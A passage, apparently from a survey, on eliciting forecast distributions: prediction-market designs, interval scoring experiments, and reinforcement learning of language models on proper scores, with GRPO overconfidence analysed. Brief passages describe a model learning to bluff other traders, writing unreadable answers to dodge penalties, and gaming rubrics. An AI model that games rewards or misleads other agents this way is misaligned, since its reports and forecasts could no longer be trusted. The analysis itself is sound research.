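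The data are even less informative about the extreme ranges, which Chen and Plott did not test separately. Across all twelve markets, the probabilities of the highest range add up to only 0.43, so if prices were calibrated, we would expect fewer than one outcome there. The prices may be biased, because in every market the ten or so prices added up to more than \$1. In theory, a trader could profit by selling one contract on each range. Chen and Plott think that fluctuating prices made this impractical, but they could not explain why the total was never too low. Rescaling reduces every price by the same proportion, so if the excess was mostly in the unlikely ranges, the rescaled distributions are still too wide.

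### Pari-mutuel tickets and the Intel test

Later work from the same laboratory at Caltech used pari-mutuel betting, which is common at racetracks. Participants buy tickets on the possible outcomes, and those holding tickets on the correct outcome share the whole pot. If 30% of the tickets are on a range, its implied probability is 30%. Someone who thinks the range is more likely than that expects to gain by buying more tickets on it. Buyers don't need to find a seller, and the organiser can't lose more than the bonus it adds to the pot.

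The drawback is that a bet reveals information, so anyone who knows something useful has a reason to wait until the last second or to place a misleading bet early. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (2003), Plott, Wit and Yang found that both bluffing and waiting made the odds less informative.

Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007), in *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, tried two remedies. To discourage waiting, they raised the ticket price every second, from 90 to 210 units of experimental money over two minutes. In some rounds they also ran the betting twice before announcing the answer, with a separate pot each time, so that participants knew the final odds from the first betting period when the second began. Groups of 9 to 19 students bet on which of six equally likely states was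 the true one. Each student had three private clues, each with a one-in-three chance of naming the true state.

The odds combined much of this scattered information, but not all of it. In the rounds without a repeat, the favourite won 71% of the time, whereas anyone who could see all the clues would have picked the winner 98% of the time.

Students also bet too much on unlikely states, a pattern known as the long-shot bias. The table combines the rounds that were not repeated and the first round of each repeated pair.

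| | First time | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite's share of tickets | 63% | 73% |
| How often the favourite won | 68% | 71% |
| Share of tickets on the three least likely states | 10% | 6% |
| How often one of those three won | 3 of 90 | 0 of 42 |

Axelrod and colleagues conclude that repeating the betting removed the bias, and that the bias came from unsettled odds rather than from how people think about small probabilities. The repetition clearly helped, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the bias disappeared or only shrank. The three least likely states still had 6% of the tickets and never won in 42 rounds, which would happen only about 7% of the time if their combined probability were really 6%. When the states are ranges of a number, the unlikely ones are usually at the ends, so a long-shot bias makes the predictive distribution too wide.

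*The Design and Testing of Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2005) tests another variant, in which participants bet in two stages. The two-stage version led to fewer "mirages", in which the odds settle on a pattern that nobody's information supports.

Intel then used a design with pari-mutuel features for several years to forecast its own sales. Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017), in *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*, describe its distributions as very accurate, especially over short horizons and for products sold directly to customers. The distributions were often more accurate than the company's internal forecast: 59% of the time, according to an earlier version of the study, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*.

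How impressive that result is depends on the number of independent comparisons. A method no better than the official forecast would have about a 4% chance of winning at least 59 of 100 independent comparisons, and about a 25% chance of winning at least 12 of 20. Sales of related products tend to rise and fall together, so the effective number of independent comparisons is smaller than the total. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The small margin at Hewlett-Packard shows that a forecast can win most comparisons while barely reducing the average error.

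### Letting traders choose the endpoints

When the organiser fixes the ranges in advance, a trader whose information doesn't match them can't use it fully. Someone who knows that the factory will ship between 155 and 165 thousand units can do little with ranges that meet at 160 thousand. The obvious remedy is many narrow ranges, with traders able to buy several at once. Dudík and colleagues describe how the Gates Hillman Prediction Market at Carnegie Mellon University did this to forecast when a new computer science building would open. It used the logarithmic market maker with 365 outcomes, one for each day of a year, and traders chose a start date and an end date for their bets.

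Traders can make a similar bet with stock options, by combining four options on a share index into a contract that pays when the index lands in a chosen range. Options on the S&P 500 for one date in December 2021 had 56 possible endpoints, which allowed about 1,500 ranges, each at least 25 points wide.

Finer ranges expose the organiser to larger losses. The maximum loss, $b\ln N$, is 2.3 times the liquidity $b$ with ten ranges and 5.9 times with 365. Gao, Chen and Pennock prove in *Betting on the Real Line* that the logarithmic market maker's possible loss has no limit if traders can bet on any interval. Setting a minimum width for bets doesn't restore a limit, because traders can buy two wide intervals that barely overlap. If they buy enough of both, nearly all the probability ends up in the overlap.

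They also extend a pari-mutuel market maker to free intervals. Its loss does have a limit, but a trader whose interval contains the outcome can now lose money. Suppose the market covers shipments from 60 to 260 thousand and starts with one share at every point. In the simplest version of their formula, the pot is the square root of the sum of the squared share counts at all points. A trader pays 8.2 for one share of the interval from 100 to 200 thousand. Others then buy ten shares of the interval from 149 to 151 thousand for a total of 5.6. If 150 thousand units ship, the pot of 27.9 is divided among twelve shares, and the trader gets back only 2.3. If 120 thousand ship, it is divided between only two shares, and the trader gets 14.

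A third option is to replace the market maker with an auctioneer, who matches orders only when the combination can't lose the auctioneer money. For example, if one trader offers \$0.60 for a contract on 60 to 150 thousand and another offers \$0.50 for 150 to 260 thousand, the auctioneer can accept both, collecting \$1.10 and paying out at most \$1. Gao and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best set of matches efficiently, even when traders can choose any endpoints. But the more intervals traders can choose from, the less likely their orders are to match.

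Dudík and colleagues later solved both the computing problem and the problem of unlimited losses. An ordinary logarithmic market maker must add up a term for every possible outcome to quote a price. Their example, an index value recorded to the cent, has 524,288 outcomes. They store the sums in a branching tree that halves the remaining outcomes at each step, so a trade needs about 19 steps instead of half a million. The prices and the possible loss are the same as the ordinary market maker's, so the possible loss still grows as the index value is recorded more precisely.

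To limit the loss, they run several markets side by side. One splits the range into halves, the next into quarters, and so on, with its own liquidity $b_k$ at each level $k$. The total loss is at most

$$\ln 2\times\sum_k k\,b_k.$$

With liquidities of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, the organiser can never lose more than about \$139, however fine the ranges become. Prices in different markets could be inconsistent, for instance if the lower half costs \$0.50 in one market while its two quarters together cost \$0.60 in another. The program corrects this by buying the cheaper version, selling the more expensive one and passing the gain on to the trader. The organiser also decides how much to pay for detail by setting the liquidity, since low liquidity on the narrow ranges means small rewards for getting them right. Dudík and colleagues tested the design with simulated traders, so we don't yet know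 how people would use it.

### Paying one person for one interval

A single forecaster doesn't need a market. Schlag and van der Weele proposed a simple payment for an interval, which gives nothing if the interval misses and more for a narrower interval if it hits. Economists often call it the interval scoring rule, but it isn't the interval score from earlier, which charges for the distance of a miss. In the version that experimenters have tested most closely, the payment for a hit is proportional to

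$$(1-w)^2,$$

where $w$ is the interval's width as a fraction of the whole range. The forecaster does best by covering the most likely values, which the interval score can leave out when a belief is lopsided.

The organiser can't ask for a particular confidence level, though. Suppose the factory's shipments can range from 0 to 300 thousand, and the forecaster's belief is a bell curve centred on 140 thousand. With a standard deviation of 30 thousand, the best interval is about 71 thousand wide and has a 76% chance of containing the outcome. With a standard deviation of 60 thousand, the best interval is 88 thousand wide and the chance falls to 54%. The intervals from a model trained on this payment would therefore be least likely to contain the outcome when the model was most uncertain, and a reader couldn't tell how likely they were to contain it from the interval alone.

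Peeters and Wolk (2017), in *Eliciting interval beliefs*, gave 72 students this payment over twenty rounds. In each round, a computer generated a line that wandered up and down at random, and the students had to predict when it would hit an upper or lower boundary, on a scale from 0 to 100. They didn't know how volatile the line was, but they watched it unfold after every prediction. The volatility was low for half of the students and high for the rest.

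Both groups gave intervals that were too wide. In the low-volatility group, the average width was 38, while the best width for someone who knew the true probabilities was 32. In the high-volatility group, the average was 45 and the best width was 30. That group also put its intervals too late, from 32 to 76 on average instead of from 21 to 51. In the second half of the experiment, the low-volatility group's intervals became about three points narrower, but the high-volatility group's became nearly three points wider.

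It might seem that the students were just being honest about how little they knew. But for anyone trying to maximize their expected payment, ignorance can't justify widths like these. Let $M(w)$ be the highest probability that an interval of width $w$ can contain. If the belief has a single peak, each extra bit of width captures no more probability than the average bit already inside, so $M'(w)\le M(w)/w$. At the best width, the gain from a better chance of a hit exactly balances the loss from a lower payment, which gives

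$$\frac{M'(w)}{M(w)}=\frac{2}{1-w}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{2}{1-w}\le\frac{1}{w} \quad\text{and}\quad w\le\tfrac13.$$

Even a student who thought every time from 0 to 100 was equally likely should have chosen a width of 33.

Risk aversion could explain wider intervals. If the students valued money by its square root, the limit would be 50 instead of 33. But Peeters and Wolk asked the students about their attitude to risk and found no significant link between the answers and the interval widths. Whatever the cause, training on the same payment would push a language model toward narrower intervals.

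In an earlier version of the study, based on 48 of the students, Peeters and Wolk (2015, working paper *Eliciting interval beliefs*) also pooled the intervals of several people into one distribution. The pooled distribution came closer to the true one as the group grew, with each additional person helping less. In the second half of the experiment, the high-volatility groups had the better pooled forecasts, even though their members did worse individually. Peeters and Wolk suggest that the members' errors were less alike and so cancelled out more.

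### Preset ranges or several point forecasts

A forecaster can describe uncertainty without choosing an interval. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, compared two ways of doing this with 282 participants. One group gave probabilities for four preset ranges, scored by a quadratic rule. The other group gave three point forecasts of the same quantity. For one forecast, the penalty for guessing too low was three times the penalty for guessing too high; for another, the penalties were equal; and for the last, the penalty for guessing too high was three times as large. These are pinball losses, so the best answers are the 0.75-quantile, the median and the 0.25-quantile, respectively, though participants never had to think about quantiles. Both groups received their pay as a chance at a fixed prize, to limit the effects of risk aversion.

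The five tasks ranged from the sum of ten dice to a past temperature in Frankfurt. Participants answered each one before and after a hint, which was weak for some participants and strong for others, making fifteen cases. In eight of them, the probabilities participants gave for preset ranges implied distributions that were too narrow. The point forecasts showed no consistent sign of this in any case. The point forecasts also took less time, and participants reacted to them more favourably.

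Part of the explanation may be how unlikely the outer ranges are. Eyting and Schmidt divided the possible values into four ranges of equal width. For the sum of ten dice, which runs from 10 to 60, each outer range has a true probability of only about 1%, and each inner range has about half. Anyone who rounds 1% down to zero is reporting that the extremes are impossible. Honest answers also reveal little about the spread in the middle, whereas honest point forecasts of about 31, 35 and 39 show it directly.

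Neither format recovers the whole distribution, because three points don't determine the rest of the curve. Eyting and Schmidt fitted four kinds of curve and judged each format by the best of them, but the measured overconfidence depended on which curve they used. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the fitting.

Preset ranges did help people who knew little. When participants estimated the number of dots on a screen or the temperature without a useful hint, their point forecasts were biased, but their forecasts using preset ranges were not. Before the hints, the two formats had similar CRPS except in the dots task, where point forecasts did worse. Strong hints generally improved point forecasts relative to preset ranges. Eyting and Schmidt's explanation is that the ranges act as anchors, which give an uninformed person an idea of where the answer probably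 lies but can distract an informed one.

A language model could pick up the same suggestion from a list of ranges in its prompt. If the ranges run from 120 to 160 thousand units, plus one at each end for everything else, the model can guess that the answer is probably near 140 thousand without knowing anything about the factory. Such a model would score well in training and then do worse when a user asked for a number without giving ranges. Trainers could check for this by asking the same question with several sets of ranges. Rounding to zero should be less of a problem for a model trained on the log score.

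### Do markets on ranges beat markets on a single number?

Hewlett-Packard and Intel compared their mechanisms with an official forecast. Neither company also ran an index contract, which pays in proportion to the number, on the same sales, so the field tests can't show whether intervals work better than an index contract. Chen and Plott ruled out a single index contract in advance, based on laboratory experiments by Plott and Sunder (1988). In those experiments, markets combined scattered information better with a separate contract for each possible outcome than with one contract whose payment varied.

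That foundation now looks weak. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, point out that the original results came from only a few observations. When they repeated the experiment with a large enough sample, the key findings largely failed to replicate. A model in which traders use only their own initial information fitted the prices better than one in which prices reflect everybody's information. Markets did reliably combine information under a different mix of features from the original experiments. They conclude that this ability is "fragile" and that we should expect it only in limited circumstances.

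Small groups may not need a market. Healy and colleagues (2010) compared several methods of collecting information in small laboratory groups. When the information was complex, a repeated poll, in which people revised their answers over several rounds, did better than a market. Hewlett-Packard's markets, with as few as seven active participants, resemble those conditions. The field results are therefore decent evidence that people in a company know things its official forecast leaves out, but they only weakly support the claim that contracts on ranges are the best way to collect that knowledge.

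A market is useful when its traders know different things, so Chen and Plott picked employees from different parts of the business. A market among copies of one language model that read the same articles has much less information to combine. If the errors of ten forecasts have the same variance, averaging the forecasts cuts the error variance by 72% when the correlation between any two errors is 0.2, but by only 18% when it is 0.8. Giving each copy different documents would help more than changing the contract.

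Bluffing could also be worse with models than with people. A student in a two-minute betting round has little time to learn how to mislead the others, but reinforcement learning would train a model to repeat any early bet that led other traders into a mistake and raised its profit. Scoring each copy separately on its own distribution removes that incentive, and the trainer can still average the distributions.

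## Reinforcement learning on yes/no outcomes

Participants in those experiments had at most a few dozen rounds to learn what earned money. A language model in training makes tens of thousands of scored forecasts, so it is much more likely to find the answers that are rewarded most. Most published training runs use events that have already resolved yes or no, and most have improved the model's forecasts. But a strictly proper score doesn't guarantee improvement, which also depends on how the training algorithm scales the rewards and what the trainer records as the outcome.

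### What the training runs gained

Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on the Polymarket and generated questions described earlier. The model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was minus the Brier score. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the untrained model scored 0.215, and the trained model scored 0.190 when seven of its answers per question were combined. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202, and the market price at the same moment scored 0.151. The trained model's combined answers closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

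A run like this also needs a rule for answers that contain no readable probability. Turtel and colleagues gave them a reward of −1, the same as for a certain forecast that turned out wrong, so the model could never gain by failing to answer. When they evaluated the models, they gave such answers a Brier score of only 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 0.5. That milder penalty would be risky in training, because a model that says 0.95 when the true chance is 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.36. It could improve its reward by writing something unreadable instead of by becoming less sure.

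In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B using the log score. They generated 5,120 training questions from news articles and had a separate, fixed language model read later news to record the outcomes. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 generated questions. An untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 and 0.226. Before training, however, Qwen3-32B was barely better than always answering 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, and it was slightly worse by the log score.

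Much of this gain could have come from adjusting the untrained model's probabilities, without reinforcement learning. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency when forecasts are grouped into bins by stated probability. For the untrained model on the Metaculus questions, it was 0.2175. Shifting the forecasts in each bin by that bin's gap lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is at least $0.2175^2 = 0.047$. Ten such corrections, calculated after the outcomes were known, would therefore have delivered about 70% of the 0.068 improvement. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing proper-score training with a separate calibration step that has the same data and computing budget.

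There is some evidence that training does more than recalibrate. In their 2026 comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. This rose from 72.5% for the untrained model to 75.1% for the one trained on the Brier score. A correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order can't change this figure.

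Ye and colleagues separated the sources of improvement more directly. Their system, AlphaBet, trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a dated news archive and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, each at about four different dates. Every forecast earned its own Brier reward. On 230 later events, the score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on the scale that runs up to 2. They then saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, and gave them to models that couldn't search:

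- With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one.
- With the same reader, the trained model's articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016.
- With no articles at all, the trained model still scored 0.035 better.

Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and more than half of that advantage appeared even when the model was given nothing to read.

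Forecasting each event at several dates also helped. A version that saw the same 1,028 events at one date each reached only 0.668. The extra dates helped early forecasts most, improving the score by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 in the last three days. The model learns from them how to forecast with different amounts of evidence, but it doesn't see any new outcomes. So if an event with a true chance of 0.3 happens, training pushes all four forecasts of it upward.

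### Reading a yes/no answer off a distribution

In March 2026, Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, described another run in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. It trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions that asked whether an event would occur before a certain date. The reward was again based on the Brier score. For evaluation, Mantic used a version of the log score on which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from a Metaculus tournament, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. These scores correspond to a rise from 65% to 69% in the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to what actually happened.

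The model produced this probability indirectly. It described several scenarios for when the event would next occur and gave each a weight and a spread of dates. A tool combined these into a single distribution, and the yes/no forecast was the probability, under that distribution, that the event would occur before the deadline.

Take the factory strike. A model might give equal weight to a quick settlement, with an average wait of 30 days, and to a deadlock, with an average wait of 300. If the waiting times are exponential, the probability that the strike ends within 60 days is

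$$0.5\,(1-e^{-60/30}) + 0.5\,(1-e^{-60/300}) = 0.52.$$

The same distribution gives 0.36 for a deadline of 30 days and 0.60 for 90 days. Answers read from one distribution are always consistent, whereas a model that outputs each probability separately might give the later deadline a lower chance.

However, the target quantity is still a yes/no outcome. The reward depends only on the distribution's value at the deadline, so any distribution that gives 0.52 at day 60 earns the same reward. Matheson and Winkler's argument for honesty at every threshold relied on hiding the threshold from the forecaster, but here the question states it. A model could learn to give good answers at the stated deadline while the rest of its distribution stayed unreliable. Checking for this would require scoring the model's forecasts of the dates themselves.

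Without the tools and the research that Mantic's system gathered beforehand, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached 38.6, the full system's starting score. Mantic removed the tools and the research together, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the distribution and how much from better evidence.

### Which proper score to train on

Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. If two rollouts give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 and it happens, their log scores differ by 0.69 but their Brier scores differ by only 0.02. A few surprising events can therefore dominate a batch under the log score, while the Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 2% forecast.

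The 2026 comparison is the best test so far of how much this matters. Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with each of five strictly proper rewards, changing nothing else, and evaluated it on 965 others. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives more weight to errors near 0.5.

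| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

The choice between the Brier and log rewards made hardly any difference compared with the gain from training. The main comparison used one run per reward, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance.

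Beta(8,8) is the exception, and its weights may explain why. It penalises a small error near 0.1 about 1,300 times less than the same error near 0.5. It is still strictly proper, but it gives almost no incentive to move a forecast from 0.15 to 0.1. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many of the right answers were in the low range, where this reward barely penalises small errors.

### Open-ended answers

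In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that yes/no questions make noisy rewards, because bad reasoning still has about an even chance of reaching the right answer. They used news articles to generate about 52,000 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. The model, Qwen3-8B, gives one answer and its probability $q$ that the answer is right. Another language model checks whether the answer matches the recorded one. The score is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

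If an answer has a true chance $\pi$ of being right and the model gives it probability $q$, the expected score is $2\pi q - q^2$. This reaches its maximum, $\pi^2$, at $q=\pi$. The score therefore rewards giving the most likely answer and an honest probability, but it gives very little for a good guess on a hard question. A name with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of at most 0.01, while "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

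Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a right answer. The same 10% guess is then worth 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on $q$, so it is still best to report the honest probability. As the theory predicts, rewarding right answers alone did badly, inflating the model's stated probabilities so much that it scored worse than if it had always reported zero.

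The final model also trained on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. On 302 later open-ended questions, it had a better Brier-type score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times its size. In an earlier comparison, training only on open-ended questions didn't improve the model's answers to yes/no questions, and training on a mixture of both kinds gave the best balance.

Ye and colleagues found a larger mismatch when they applied this method to GLM-4.5-Air and tested it on questions that ask for a probability for every option. The trained model scored 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731. They point out that the model had trained on fixed sets of articles and searched less than before. The target probably mattered too, because it covers only one answer and its probability, so Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. If three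 candidates have chances of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, an honest answer of "the first, 0.50" becomes 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which worsens the expected score by 0.08.

### How dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

All of these successful runs leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this division makes models overconfident even when the reward is strictly proper.

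The problem appears with only two rollouts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.70, and the reward is minus the Brier score. In the table, the first three columns of numbers give the higher report's reward minus the group's average, and the last gives the weighted average after dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reports | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Weighted average | After division |
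|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 and 0.72 | +0.012 | −0.028 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.88 and 0.92 | +0.004 | −0.036 | −0.008 | +0.4 |

Without the division, reports of 0.68 and 0.72 are equally good, because both are 0.02 away from the true probability of 0.7. Between 0.88 and 0.92, the update correctly favours 0.88. Reporting 0.92 instead gains a little if the event happens, which is likely, but loses much more if it doesn't. Because of this difference in size, the model scores best on average by reporting the probability it believes.

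The division makes the two amounts equal, so the higher report now gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. When the true chance is 0.7, its average reward is $0.7-0.3=+0.4$ whatever the two reports' values, because only their order matters, as with the rank rewards discussed earlier. Training therefore pushes the report toward 1 whenever the true chance is above one half and toward 0 whenever it is below, just as a reward for correct yes/no calls would.

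Ye and colleagues derive the general result for large groups. Let $q(k)$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the rollouts' rewards if $k$ happens. With the division, the update moves the model toward a different set of probabilities,

$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An outcome that leaves the rollouts with similar rewards gets too much weight. For a yes/no question with reports clustered closely around $r$, this becomes

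$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If the true chance and the reports are both 0.70, the formula squares the odds of 7 to 3, which gives an effective target of 0.84. As the reports follow the target, it keeps rising, to 0.93 when they reach 0.84 and to 0.97 when they reach 0.93. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help, because the formula is the same for every smooth strictly proper rule. Bereket and Leskovec found almost no distortion early in training, when the reports are widely scattered, so the problem can be hard to see at first. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one option to another.

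Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. With the division, the model learned to report the lowest available value when the true rate was below one half and the highest when it was above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both tests, accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, so a trainer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

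Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on world events, and the models trained with the division had worse Brier scores than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. When the reward was the Brier score, the trained models scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. When the reward was the log score, they scored 0.779 and 0.687. About half of the difference in the first pair comes from unreadable answers, which were far more common with the division. The second pair is better evidence of the division's effect because unreadable answers were rare in both runs.

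Turtel and colleagues (2025) saw the same drift in their 14-billion-parameter model. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. These shares don't prove overconfidence by themselves, because a good forecaster should be nearly certain about many Polymarket questions. But in some of the extreme cases, the model's reasoning included statements that the event was merely unlikely or that the model might have missed something.

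### One outcome is a noisy label

Removing the division corrects the average update, but each update still depends on luck. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and a model has to learn to report 0.7 rather than 0.8. The Brier score for 0.8 is better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't. On average 0.8 loses by 0.01, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.09 from one question to the next. It takes about 340 similar questions for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero. Distinguishing 0.75 from 0.7 takes about 1,300, because halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed.

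Sampling more rollouts doesn't remove this noise, because all the rollouts on a question share one outcome. Training on the same questions again doesn't remove it either. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in chronological order, because the model started to memorise the outcomes on repeated passes.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied this problem in American football. At each play, a 7-billion-parameter model states the probability that the team with the ball will win. The label for every play is the game's final result, so a single upset mislabels the whole game. Rewarding the model on the result made its calibration worse and turned its written reasoning into incoherent arguments for the probability it gave.

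To deal with the noise, they scored the forecast against how often teams in similar situations won in past games. If that rate is 0.7, a forecast of 0.8 always scores 0.01 worse than a forecast of 0.7, regardless of who wins. To protect the model's reasoning, they either had it answer without reasoning or applied the training updates only to the answer. When it answered without reasoning, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general-purpose model without this training.

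Damaged reasoning has also appeared in other work. When Turtel and colleagues removed GRPO's division, their model became less extreme but sometimes mixed Chinese with English or broke off in the middle of words. They added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Xu and colleagues warn of a subtler problem, that training on a single outcome teaches the model to argue for whatever happened instead of weighing what was known at the time.

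Excluding the reasoning from the updates prevents this, but then the model can't learn to reason or search better. In AlphaBet, that would have ruled out the gain from finding better articles and any part of the larger gain that came from thinking about them more carefully.

Another response is to reward the research as well as the forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains search agents with a rubric, and one version gives a separate reward for each segment of the research. This can identify which parts of the research were good, whereas a reward based only on the outcome gives every step the same credit. One of the trained models was right on 27 of the 29 questions where its confidence was at least 90%, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 77% to 99%. But a rubric isn't a scoring rule, so a model can learn to produce research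 that the rubric favours without forecasting any better.

### Scoring against a frequency or a price

A past frequency averages out luck over many cases, but it also averages out the differences between them. Suppose teams in a certain position won 70% of the time, but strong teams won 85% and weak teams 55%, in equal numbers. A model scored against the 70% learns to predict 0.70 for both, even if it can distinguish strong teams from weak ones. If it were scored against results, it could learn to predict 0.85 and 0.55, improving its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. Dividing the past games into finer groups preserves more of these differences but leaves fewer games in each group. With 50 games, the estimate of a true rate of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.065.

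Singh and colleagues report a sign of this ceiling. On their target, a simple table of estimates had the same Brier score as their trained model, and the betting market's small remaining advantage came from live information that neither the table nor the model had. Bereket and Leskovec make a related objection to training on estimated probabilities, which is that the estimates have to be good to begin with and limit how precise the model can become. Many questions about world events also have no useful frequency, since nobody can look up, for example, how often a government has suspended a particular tariff in circumstances like the present ones.

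Many such questions have a market price, which reflects the details of the case. The price can even be a better label than the outcome if traders know everything the model knows. Suppose two questions look identical to the model, but traders have inside knowledge and price one at 0.85 and the other at 0.55. If the prices are right, 70% of such events happen, and the average price is also 0.70. The model would learn to predict 0.70 from either label, but the prices vary much less than the outcomes do.

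Turtel and colleagues' 2025 run suggests how large this benefit could be. The trained model's Brier score was 0.190. If Polymarket's prices were exactly right, 0.151 of that, or about four fifths, would be due to chance that no trader could have foreseen. Scoring the model against prices instead of outcomes would remove that part.

Rewarding a model for matching the market price is a problem when the model knows something that traders don't. If it has read a report that raises the chance of an event from 0.55 to 0.70 while the price is still 0.55, it gets a higher reward for ignoring the report.

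How much this drawback matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who needs probabilities for events that have no market would probably be satisfied with a model that imitates good traders. Levy trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that came closer to market probabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. However, we can't tell from closeness to the market whether either model was right where the market was wrong.

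A trader needs forecasts that differ from the market price. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues had their model bet one share on each of the 1,265 test questions, paying the market price plus a one-cent fee. It made \$52, although its Brier score was worse than the market's. If the outcomes were independent, the profit from that many bets would vary by luck with a standard deviation of about \$14, so the \$52 is hard to dismiss as luck, but the \$13 lead over o1 could easily be chance. A model that copied the price perfectly would have had no reason to choose either side of a bet, and betting on every question anyway would have lost it about \$13 in fees if the prices were right.

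A trainer could also compromise by scoring forecasts against the average of the market price and the outcome. The model would learn only half of the market's errors, and luck in the outcome would add a quarter as much variance to the label.

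## Reinforcement learning on numbers and distributions

Every training run in the previous section used recorded outcomes that were not numbers, even Mantic's, in which the model first built a distribution over dates. When the outcome is a number, a trainer can score either a single predicted number or a whole predicted distribution against it. A few experiments have kept the model fixed and changed only that choice. In most of them, the model predicts measurements, such as how fast a program runs, rather than world events.

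### Stated and sampled distributions

A language model can give a distribution in two ways. It can state the whole distribution in one answer, such as a 0.6 probability that shipments will be 100 thousand and a 0.4 probability that they will be 200 thousand. Or it can give one figure per answer, and a user can collect many answers and treat them as the distribution. A model with the factory forecaster's probabilities would then give 100 thousand in about 60% of its answers and 200 thousand in the rest.

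A stated distribution is easy to reward because each rollout contains a complete forecast and can get its own CRPS. A sampled distribution is harder to reward, because scoring each rollout separately by squared or absolute error would push them all toward the mean or the median and remove the spread that reflects the model's uncertainty. To preserve that spread, the reward has to depend on the whole set of rollouts.

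### Scoring a set of rollouts

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, designed such a reward. For $K$ rollouts with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and a recorded value $y$, the set's reward is minus its CRPS:

$$R=-\frac1K\sum_{k}|p_k-y|+\frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{\ell}|p_k-p_\ell|.$$

Giving this number to every rollout would teach the model nothing, because GRPO reinforces only differences within a group. Park and colleagues therefore credit each rollout with its contribution, which is the set's reward minus the reward $R_{-k}$ that the set would earn without it:

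$$R_k=R-R_{-k}.$$

In their example, the recorded value is 5 and the rollouts are 3, 4 and 8. The average distance to 5 is 2 and the spread term is 1.11, so the set's reward is 1.11 − 2 = −0.89. Without the 3, the set's reward would be −1, so the 3 receives the difference, 0.11. Removing only the 4 or only the 8 would lower the set's reward to −1.25, so each of those receives 0.36.

| Rollout | Squared-error reward | Minus group average | Credit from the set | Minus group average |
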